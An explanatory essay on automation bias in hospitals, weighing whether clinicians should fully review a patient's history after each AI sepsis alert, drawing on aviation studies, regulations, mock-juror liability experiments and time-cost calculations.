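# Automation bias and the work of checking AI alerts against a patient's full history

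## Alerts, patient records and reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It has become a practical concern in hospitals because physicians and nurses now work with clinical decision support, software that uses patient data to produce warnings, risk scores or recommendations. Some of this software runs only when a clinician opens it, whereas an alert is a message sent automatically when a rule or a model's prediction triggers it.

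Many alerts concern sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Untreated sepsis can kill within days, sometimes within hours, so hospitals want early warning of it. Many less dangerous conditions have the same early signs, so somebody has to tell them apart from sepsis. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician who receives output such as these alerts as "the final filter", and warns that people do not always filter well or consistently.

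### From the bedside to the screen

An invented patient, a woman of 72, is on the second day after a hip replacement. At 2 p.m. a nurse measures a temperature of 38.2 °C, a pulse of 104 and 22 breaths a minute, and enters them in the electronic health record. An hour earlier the laboratory sent a white-cell count of 13,000 per microlitre to the same record. The decision-support software checks each new entry against a rule with four criteria that a consensus conference of physicians published in 1992: a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and a white-cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000. The software issues an alert when at least two values are abnormal, and all four of hers are.

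When her physician opens the chart, a box on the screen shows the four values and three orders ready to sign: blood cultures, a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen) and a broad-spectrum antibiotic.

The physician can accept the alert and sign, or override it by dismissing it or deciding against its advice. The physician can also make a targeted check of only the data most likely to show whether the alert is right, which for this patient might be the wound, the medication list and the trend in her pulse since the operation. The most thorough response is a full review, in which the physician rereads the record and reassesses the patient before accepting or rejecting the alert. These responses overlap in practice. For example, a physician who left the bedside a minute ago may override the alert in two seconds with very good reason.

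Checking a patient's history can change how a physician interprets an alert without showing whether the alert is correct. Surgery alone can raise temperature, pulse and white-cell count for a day or two. If the medication list also includes prednisolone, a steroid that raises the white-cell count even without infection, the case for the alert is weaker. But steroids also weaken the body's defences against infection, which is a reason to worry more, so the physician still has to examine the patient.

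### What there is to read

A hospital record holds vital signs, laboratory results, imaging reports, allergies, and the drugs that physicians ordered and nurses gave. It also holds notes, including admission, daily progress and nursing notes, specialists' opinions, and discharge summaries from earlier stays. Software can easily sort and plot the numbers, but the reasoning, such as why someone stopped a drug two years ago, is mostly in the notes, and a reader has to search for it.

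Emergency physicians have little time to search a patient's record. They often take on three or more new patients an hour, which *Call me Dr Ishmael*, a 2024 study of the notes available at emergency visits, converts to an average of 20 minutes per patient. That time covers the interview, examination, tests, treatments, calls to consultants, discharge instructions and counselling, as well as a quick search of the record. If a physician split it evenly across those eight tasks, the record would get two and a half minutes, enough to read about 600 words at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The study also found that the number of notes available to physicians had risen significantly over a decade. Emergency physicians are an extreme case because they usually have not met the patient before, whereas a ward physician on the third day of an admission already knows much of the history.

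Repeated text and awkward software also make long records hard to check. Critics complain that physicians carry old text forward from one progress note to the next, so Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, measured how closely successive daily notes on the same patient resembled each other, using a sample from 1,000 hospital admissions. Anyone reading a note with repeated text has to find what is new and decide whether the rest still holds. In *Assessing the Impact on Electronic Health Record Burden After Five Years*, a 2025 study at a Canadian mental health organisation, one psychiatrist complained that opening an emergency department note blocked the view of other documents, and another that the filters could not pick out the needed document in a long chart. Better design could fix these faults in one organisation's software,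 but a patient with twenty years of illness would still have a long history to check.

A system's verification burden is the time and mental effort it takes to check its output. Part of that burden is cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory and attention. A physician is under a high load when comparing three days of blood results while trying to remember a drug's start date and answering a nurse's question. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. A resident who has spent an hour working through alerts might rate mental demand and frustration high and physical effort low.

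### Rules, risk scores and written advice

How much work it takes to check advice depends partly on how the software produced it. The alert in the example comes from a rule that people wrote, and the physician can see in seconds that 104 is more than 90. That confirms that the software applied the rule correctly, but not that the four values indicate sepsis in this woman. The rule doesn't take hip operations or steroids into account.

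Engineers train a machine-learning model to produce a risk score using the records of past patients, some of whom developed sepsis. The simplest models multiply each measurement by a weight learned from those records, add up the products and convert the total into a probability. More complex models combine dozens of measurements in ways that nobody can follow by hand. The software recalculates the score as new data arrive and sends an alert when the score crosses a threshold. A physician who sees "sepsis risk 62%" cannot redo the calculation and can only ask whether the number seems reasonable given everything else about the patient.

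Large language models, AI systems that read and write text, can give reasons for their advice. Given the woman's notes, such a model might write that she probably has a wound infection, cite her fever and a nurse's remark about redness, and recommend an antibiotic. The physician can follow this argument, which is an advantage over a number alone. But the model can also write fluently about redness that no nurse recorded, so the physician needs to check each factual statement against the record.

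Whichever method the hospital uses, someone has to choose how readily the system sends an alert. The usual measure of the result is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct:

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that a score with a low threshold flags 40 of them along with 160 patients who do not have it. Of the 200 alerts, 40 are correct, which is a positive predictive value of 20%. If the hospital raises the threshold, the score might flag 30 of the septic patients and 45 of the others. The positive predictive value would then be 40%, but the score would miss 20 cases instead of 10.

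Alerts with a low positive predictive value take up physicians' time and can also cause alert fatigue, which is reduced attention to alerts after exposure to many that were irrelevant or false. A physician who has dismissed thirty false sepsis alerts in a week may close the thirty-first without reading it, even though that patient may have sepsis. Alert fatigue is roughly the opposite of automation bias, but the same physician can be prone to both, dismissing sepsis alerts that are often false while trusting a drug-dose calculator that has never visibly failed.

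### Monitoring a machine

The worry that people supervise automatic systems poorly is older than this software. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed process plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators largely to monitor the system, and to take over when something went wrong. Both tasks are hard, and Bainbridge thought automation made them harder.

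Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Engineers also installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more dimensions into account, so no person can check in real time whether it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by. She called this monitoring "an impossible task". If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient.

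Operators of manual plants used to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automated system hasn't had that time, and so acts on minimal information until there is time to check and think. Bainbridge also cited a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

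Not all of this applies to a hospital ward. Physicians do not watch a dial for hours, and they have evidence that the software lacks. They can press on the patient's abdomen or ask her how she feels, so their task is not impossible. But Ephrath's result applies fairly well, because a full review after every alert means making the decision from scratch and checking the computer as well.

In their 1998 paper *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights. They defined the bias by the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". For example, a physician might read a high sepsis score and skip the chest and wound examination they would otherwise have done.

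Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as when a physician starts antibiotics because of an alert although the patient has no infection. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an old man with sepsis has no fever and his score stays below the alert threshold, so his physician overlooks a nurse's note that he has become confused. Checking alerts can prevent only commission errors, because omission errors happen when there is no alert to check.

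Complacency is closely related to automation bias and means poor monitoring of an automated system, especially one that rarely fails. For example, after a year without a visible mistake, a ward team might not notice that its sepsis software has stopped receiving laboratory results. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Hospital physicians normally handle several tasks at once.

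### The engine fire and the student pilots

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) repeats a result often cited in writing on automation bias. In a simulated engine fire, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its faulty advice and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. The figures come from a flight-simulator experiment reported in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992).

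The result comes from only twelve two-pilot crews at one US airline, according to *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994), which reanalysed videotapes of the same flights. Four crews used a paper checklist, four used an electronic one on which they had to touch every item, and four used an electronic one that automatically detected the completion of most items. Just after take-off, a fire warning flashed for nine seconds. Both engines then lost power, the right one much more than the left. One of the four paper crews and five of the eight electronic crews mistakenly shut down the left engine.

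The 25% is a single crew, and the 75% is presumably three of the four crews with the self-sensing checklist, although Segal's count combines the two electronic groups. If the type of checklist had made no difference and six of the twelve crews were going to err, chance alone would have put one or none of those six in the paper group about 27% of the time. Segal remarks that Mosier did not do a rigorous statistical analysis of the finding. The accounts also differ on the cause. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the checklist wrongly advised the shutdown, while Segal describes a brief warning, confusing symptoms in both engines and a checklist that tracked completed items. An expert observer in the cockpit rated the self-sensing crews highest for communication and decision making, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.88 for the paper crews.

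The crews that kept both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft, which does fit the usual reading. But twelve crews are too few to estimate a rate, and the engine fire is better treated as an illustration.

A later NASA-funded experiment by Skitka, reported in *Automation*, provides firmer evidence. In a simplified flight task, 80 undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

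The aid gave no instruction on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. Only one student followed none. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid was right most of the time. Both groups rated the task as equally difficult and reported the same effort.

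These were students earning course credit, and no lives were at stake, so the rates are weak evidence about physicians, whom researchers have since studied in separate experiments. The pattern is harder to dismiss. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the pattern.

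Any policy on checking alerts needs to consider why people follow a machine they do not fully trust. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, such as a physician who does not open the medication list, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. A physician with the strong form might see the steroid on the list, find a clean wound and a well patient, and still treat for sepsis because the score is high. Requiring physicians to look at more of the record could reduce weak automation bias but might do nothing about the strong form. These philosophers would not call it automation bias if an unreasonable workload left no chance to check. That may be fair to the physician, but the patient still gets the wrong treatment.

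Hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce clinicians' mental work, and AHRQ points out that clinicians may review the output less carefully to get that benefit. Physicians have to check enough to catch the AI's errors before they reach the patient, but not so much that they use up the time the alert was supposed to save.

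## The view that an alert calls for a full review of the patient

The most cautious policy is to review the patient fully after every alert. On this view, an alert is only a reason to look at the patient again, and the physician should reach a judgement that would be justified without it. Supporters argue that the software uses only some of the clinical information, and that the physician is responsible for what happens next.

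### One alert, two patients

Suppose a man of 70 is in hospital with a broken wrist after a fall. His white-cell count is 31,000 per microlitre and his pulse is 96, while his temperature and breathing are normal. His count and pulse meet two of the four criteria in the 1992 rule, so the software issues a sepsis alert. The count is more than twice the threshold. But a haematologist's letter from seven years ago records chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing cancer that fills the blood with abnormal white cells, and his count has stayed between 26,000 and 33,000 ever since. A count of 31,000 is normal for him, and pain from his wrist could explain his pulse.

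A woman in the next room has the same two readings and triggers the same alert, but her white-cell count was 7,000 last month.

Some invented numbers show how much the letter matters. Suppose that 5% of patients like these develop sepsis, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a fast pulse is twice as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it, and a high white-cell count four times as common. If the two signs are independent, the woman's odds are:

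(1 ÷ 19) × 2 × 4 = 8 ÷ 19, or a probability of about 30%

The man's count would be high whether or not he had sepsis, so it is almost no evidence of sepsis and the factor of four no longer applies. His odds are 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%. But this leukaemia also weakens the immune system, and if it doubles his starting odds, the probability rises to about 17%. The physician might reasonably treat the woman at once, but examine the man and repeat his tests before treating him.

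An engineer could fix this fault by adding leukaemia to the model's inputs. Supporters of full review would reply that something else will always be missing, such as a letter from another hospital or what the patient told a nurse this morning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also expects clinicians to know things that the software does not. Its guidance to developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes a clinician weighing a recommendation along with "other information and factors of which the [health care professional] is aware".

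The leukaemia example supports a full review less than it seems to, because a targeted check of the man's old blood counts on a graph would reveal the explanation in seconds. The better argument is that a targeted check works only if the physician knows where to look. In the earlier example of the woman with the new hip, her physician might reasonably put her fever down to the operation. But the fever is much more dangerous if a surgeon removed her spleen after a car crash thirty years ago, because people without a spleen can die of certain infections within a day or two. If only an old discharge summary mentions the removal, checking her wound, medication list and pulse trend would not reveal it.

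So a full review can protect against wrongly dismissing an alert as well as wrongly accepting one, but invented patients can't be used to measure how often it does either.

### The physician answers for the decision

Physicians often make the legal argument themselves. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study, a psychiatrist imagined a colleague trusting a machine to assess a patient who then died by suicide. The psychiatrist thought the colleague would be at fault, because "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it". Regulators and legislators have written that oversight into several rules, which differ in whom they apply to and what people are expected to review.

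The FDA regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, FDA notes, Congress excluded some decision support from that definition. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
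4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The agency's current interpretation dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. In *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington judged that the January revision kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways.

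FDA says developers should explain the basis of a recommendation by stating the software's purpose and the patients it is for, listing the data it uses, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. In one of the agency's examples, software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease meets the criterion because it shows how the patient's details match the practice guidelines and whether any expected information was absent. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet it, partly because it does not show the clinician which facts from the record it used or which mattered most.

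Sepsis alerts also fail, because the agency does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion. It says that a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis", and that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when people have too little time to consider other information. It therefore treats software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device, along with software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration.

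Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a broader rule on human oversight. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the article requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

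Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

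Most AI decision support will probably count as high-risk under the AI Act because European device law already requires an outside body to assess it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. That could change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for such products, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Under the current rules, hospitals would mostly have the duties of a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system. Those duties include telling staff about human oversight, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*.

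The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations drawn from a patient's medical record. They may do so only if they act within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI in this way. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation of the Act and up to $25,000 for each knowing one.

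As first introduced in the Texas Legislature, the bill went further and would have required practitioners to review all information obtained through the AI process to ensure its accuracy. The present wording came from a House amendment.

### Being able to review and having to

None of these rules requires a physician to reread a patient's whole record after an alert. The FDA's fourth criterion determines whether software counts as a device, based on what the software makes possible, and places no duty on the physician who uses it. It also doesn't cover sepsis alerts, because the agency thinks a clinician would have too little time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, let alone the whole record. Article 14 likewise requires developers and hospitals to equip people for oversight but doesn't specify what a physician must read.

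The Texas law requires practitioners to review what the AI produced. If a language model drafts a note about the woman with the new hip, her physician has to review the note, but the law does not mention the discharge summary from thirty years ago. Even the earlier, stricter version covered only information that came from the AI. Other states may have stricter laws.

Lawmakers can require a specific check when they want one. When AI identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, Article 14 forbids anyone to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The article has no comparable rule for medical software.

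A supporter of full review could answer that reviewing the "basis" of a recommendation properly would mean reading the rest of the record. FDA says that a recommendation should rest on inputs that do not omit material information, and a physician can't tell whether the software has missed something important without knowing what else is in the record. This is the best argument that a duty to review the basis implies a duty to review the full record, and it is somewhat persuasive when the physician has never met the patient.

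It still doesn't show that an alert calls for a full review. A physician who sees that a sepsis score used four measurements and no diagnoses can go straight to the list of diagnoses. That check might miss the old splenectomy, but a tired physician might also miss it on page 200 of a full review. The agency also wants developers to avoid information overload by putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available as appropriate, which is closer to a targeted check than to a full review.

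### Mock jurors and the cost of disagreeing

Malpractice law could still create the duty that these rules leave out. In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues generally has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. A physician breaches the duty by failing to do what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same circumstances. American juries usually decide whether that happened after hearing experts from both sides, whereas German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

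Real cases are slow and are mostly settled, so researchers present invented ones to members of the public. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first such experiment on medical AI, with a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI system on her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the advice or chose the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

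Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with adults in the United States and Germany, and with 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The public's average ratings are below, and higher numbers mean less blame.

| AI advice and physician's response | Tobia and colleagues, US adults | Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults | Tacconelli and colleagues, German adults |
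|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

A physician who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating in all three groups, but that physician had also given five times the usual dose. It is fairer to compare the two physicians who gave the standard dose. In the first experiment, the one who agreed with the AI scored 1.22 points higher than the one who overruled it, although both patients came to harm. The gap was only 0.42 points among Americans in the 2023 repeat and 0.30 among German adults. The German physicians also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it, at 6.03 against 5.31. But their ratings of the two physicians who gave the standard dose differed too little to rule out chance.

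Radiologists who miss an abnormality look worse if they overruled an AI system that had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

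The evidence that comes closest to supporting full review is a second experiment by members of the same group, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The researchers told 282 people about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other they read it both before and after. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large with about 140 people in each group.

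The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the extra reading did not help the patient. It did make the radiologist look more careful, but about half the participants still sided against the radiologist who read twice. A physician who overrides a sepsis alert after a documented full review might get similar credit, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments compared physicians who read all of a patient's history with physicians who read part of it. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both radiology studies, told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. The main objection to this view is the wider burden of review.

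Fear of blame could also lead physicians to check less. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, told Penn State that several biases are "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI", because a radiologist who disagrees and is wrong will have that used against them. Patients then go through follow-up scans and tests they may not need. On a ward, the equivalent would be to sign the antibiotic order whenever a sepsis alert appears, which a physician can do without reading the record. An unneeded antibiotic is presumably less likely to lead to a lawsuit than an untreated infection.

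This is why some complain that courts and hospitals expect superhuman judgement from physicians. To avoid blame, a physician would have to follow the advice whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong, without being told which is which. In the earlier example, 40 of the 200 alerts were correct. A physician who judged 95% of each kind correctly would be doing remarkably well, but would still dismiss the alerts for two patients with sepsis and treat eight patients who did not have it. A full review might reduce these errors but could not eliminate them. A jury hearing a case about one of the two patients with sepsis would not hear about the 190 alerts that the physician judged correctly.

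Jurors also know the outcome, since all of these experiments start with an injured patient. In a real case, the patient's lawyer has months to find the one line about a missing spleen, while the physician had to find it that afternoon without knowing it was there. The legal standard partly allows for this, since Tacconelli and colleagues describe it as what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. A court might therefore expect a ward physician with a quiet hour to have read the old summary, but excuse an emergency physician for missing it with two and a half minutes for the whole record.

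## The view that full review costs more than it returns

A physician who spends ten minutes rereading one patient's record has ten fewer minutes for other patients, and many alerts are false. Critics of full review therefore consider its effect on all the patients the physician treats that day. They think that when a hospital requires a full review after every alert, a few patients are diagnosed earlier but others lose care, mostly without anyone noticing.

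### Alerts added to an unchanged day

In *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026), Kalgi Modi of Johns Hopkins University's business school argues that hospitals often add decision support to existing workflows without removing any other task. When software flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, a clinician often has to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even if the clinical picture is already clear. This "verification work", as Modi calls it, can mean dozens of alerts a shift in hospital wards and intensive care, some overlapping or contradictory because different vendors' products run side by side.

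Suppose the physician treating the woman with the new hip had examined her shortly before the alert, found a clean wound and planned to repeat her blood tests that evening. The physician would learn nothing new from the alert but would still have to open it, read four familiar values, choose a reason for the override and perhaps type a sentence of explanation.

Some hospitals also track how often clinicians override the software. Clinicians there may feel that they have to explain more when they ignore advice than when they follow it, and Modi writes that "following the recommendation might seem safer than using one's own judgment". Fear of a lawsuit can have the same effect, but here the pressure comes from the hospital. A busy physician has a reason to sign the antibiotic order if an override needs a written explanation and signing does not.

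This perspective article contains no new measurements, so it is better evidence of how the problem could arise than of how common it is. One of its citations looks wrong. Modi credits a 2022 journal paper with the finding that clinicians who received more alerts reported more emotional exhaustion, but dblp, a bibliographic database, lists two other papers on the pages given, neither about alerts. The general point about verification has some support elsewhere. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed good-quality AI-drafted reports but saved no time overall, because they remained responsible for the content and still had to verify all of it.

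Modi wants hospitals to keep oversight, and recommends that they remove low-value tasks before adding alerts and let clinicians override advice without unnecessary administration. These changes would reduce the paperwork around a review, but a physician would still need time to read the record.

### Minutes per patient found

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, which gives 40 true alerts and 95 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 30%. Checking every alert would require reading about 3.4 patient histories for each true alert.

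If each full review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 135 alerts takes 22.5 hours, or about 34 minutes for each of the 40 true cases. But physicians and nurses notice many sick patients without software. If they had already recognised half of the 40, the alerts would identify only 20 new cases, with about 68 minutes of review for each.

The cost per case rises quickly as the condition becomes rarer. The table uses the same model and the same assumption that clinicians had already recognised half the true cases.

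| Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Total time for ten-minute reviews | Review time per true case | Review time per new case | Time per new case with a one-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 22.5 hours | 34 min | 68 min | 7 min |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 19 hours | 71 min | 143 min | 14 min |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 17.8 hours | 134 min | 268 min | 27 min |

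When the condition becomes five times rarer, the total time falls by only about a fifth, because nearly all of it goes on false alerts. A better model helps, but most of its alerts can still be false. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) put the rate of physical deterioration on general wards at about 20 per 1,000 patient-days, the rate used in the middle row. At that rate, even if a score detected 99% of cases and wrongly flagged only 4% of other patients, about a third of its alerts would be correct.

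The last column overstates the benefit of the short check because it assumes that one minute is enough to settle every alert correctly. More realistically, a physician would use the minute to dismiss the obvious false alarms and give the rest a full review. Suppose that, in the first row, the physician dismisses 60 of the 95 false alerts but also wrongly dismisses four of the 40 true ones. The 135 short checks and 71 full reviews then take about 14 hours. That is nearly eight and a half hours less than reviewing everything, but the physician misses four true cases, perhaps including a patient whose missing spleen is mentioned only in an old discharge summary.

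The number of physicians sharing the work determines whether any of these totals is too high. Johansson, Guyatt and Montori (2023), in *Guidelines should consider clinicians' time needed to treat*, raised the same problem about clinical guidelines, which rarely account for the time their recommendations take. They cite a simulation in which a US primary care physician with 2,500 typical adult patients would need up to 27 hours per working day to follow every applicable guideline. Their remedy, which Niklasson, Montori and Johansson (2025) describe in *Prioritizing Patients With the Greatest Care Needs*, is to multiply the time a recommendation takes per patient by the number of eligible patients and express the result as a share of all available clinician time.

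By the same method, a single sepsis alert appears to add little work. If the middle row describes one day on the wards, a physician with 15 patients would get between one and two alerts and spend about 17 minutes reviewing them, roughly 3% of a ten-hour day. Two dozen alerts a shift, the low end of Modi's "dozens", would take four hours. The objection therefore applies mainly to a rule requiring full review of every alert a hospital switches on, and much less to one well-chosen alert.

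### When a review is worth its time

The calculation so far treats every true case as equally worth finding and every minute as equally costly. A general rule has to allow both to vary. A review is worth doing when:

chance that it changes care × benefit if it does > minutes it takes × value of a minute to other patients

The chance that a review changes care differs from the chance that the alert is right. If a patient has a sepsis score of 90% and is already on the right antibiotic, a review will probably change nothing. A patient with a score of 30% whom nobody has examined since the morning could benefit much more. A review can also help when the alert is false, for example by stopping an unneeded antibiotic or revealing a different illness. Measuring review time in minutes per true case leaves out those benefits.

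Physicians rarely put a number on the benefit, but they can say how many wasted efforts they would accept for one success. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor should recommend a biopsy only when the risk of one is above 10%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 9, which implies that the doctor considers missing the cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

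A physician who would accept at most ten full reviews for each new case of sepsis would find full review worthwhile in the first row of the table, which requires about 7 per new case, but not in the other two, which require about 14 and 27. If the check took one minute instead of ten, the same physician might accept a hundred per new case, and all three rows would be within that limit. Romero-Brufau and colleagues similarly argue that warning scores with many false alerts may be acceptable when the outcome is often fatal and a brief assessment can confirm or rule out the problem.

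The acceptable number of reviews per case also depends on how much treatment helps. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, so it is worth giving only to people whose risk is at least 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. By the same logic, hospitals should accept more reviews per case for illnesses that respond better to early treatment.

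Time spent reading one patient's history matters more to other patients at some times of day than at others. At 3 a.m. on a quiet ward, ten minutes of reading may displace nothing important, but in a full emergency department they may delay someone with chest pain. Capacity also limits how many patients ambulance crews can prioritise. *Prehospital early warning scores for adults with suspected sepsis* argues that if crews prioritised more than five people for each case of sepsis, they would risk overstretching emergency departments, and priority would start to lose its meaning.

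Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treats clinicians' attention as a limited resource like beds, so giving it to one patient denies it to another. In a simulation, 500 invented patients competed for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. Giving these to the patients with the most to gain produced 18–25% more benefit than giving them to anyone above a fixed risk threshold, although the predictions were equally accurate. The design partly explains the difference, since the first policy aimed directly at the benefit that the simulation measured. But full review after every alert is also a fixed-threshold policy, and it gives the same ten minutes to a patient who is already on antibiotics as to one nobody has seen since the morning.

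Review quality may also fall as the number of reviews rises. AHRQ links automation bias to high workload as well as time pressure. A physician on the twentieth review of a shift may open every document and still defer to the score.

### One missed death

Supporters of full review have a strong reply, which is that one prevented death can justify a great many wasted reviews. Suppose one in 20 of the newly found patients would have died without earlier treatment. In the first row of the table, 22.5 hours of review reveal 20 new cases and so would prevent one death. Few hospitals would refuse to spend three days of a physician's time to save a life.

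That is a good argument against ignoring alerts, but a weaker one against the short check followed by selective reviews, which would find most of the same patients. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, compares a fast method with a careful one by dividing the minutes saved by the added errors. In one of its examples, consultants who used the language model GPT-4 finished a task 11.5 minutes sooner on average, but their share of correct answers was 24.5 percentage points lower. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

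For the sepsis alerts, the short check saved 505 minutes and wrongly dismissed four cases. If clinicians had already recognised two of the four, the cost is two missed patients:

505 minutes ÷ 2 ≈ 250 minutes saved per missed patient

If one in every 20 missed patients dies, that is about 84 hours per death prevented, nearly four times the earlier figure. A hospital that could get those hours by hiring another physician should probably still do so. But on a given afternoon the number of physicians on duty is fixed, so the hours have to come from other patients, some of whom are also in danger. Eighty-four hours is about 505 ten-minute periods, so on these numbers full review saves more lives than the short check only if ten minutes of a physician's ordinary care prevents a death less often than about once in 500 times.

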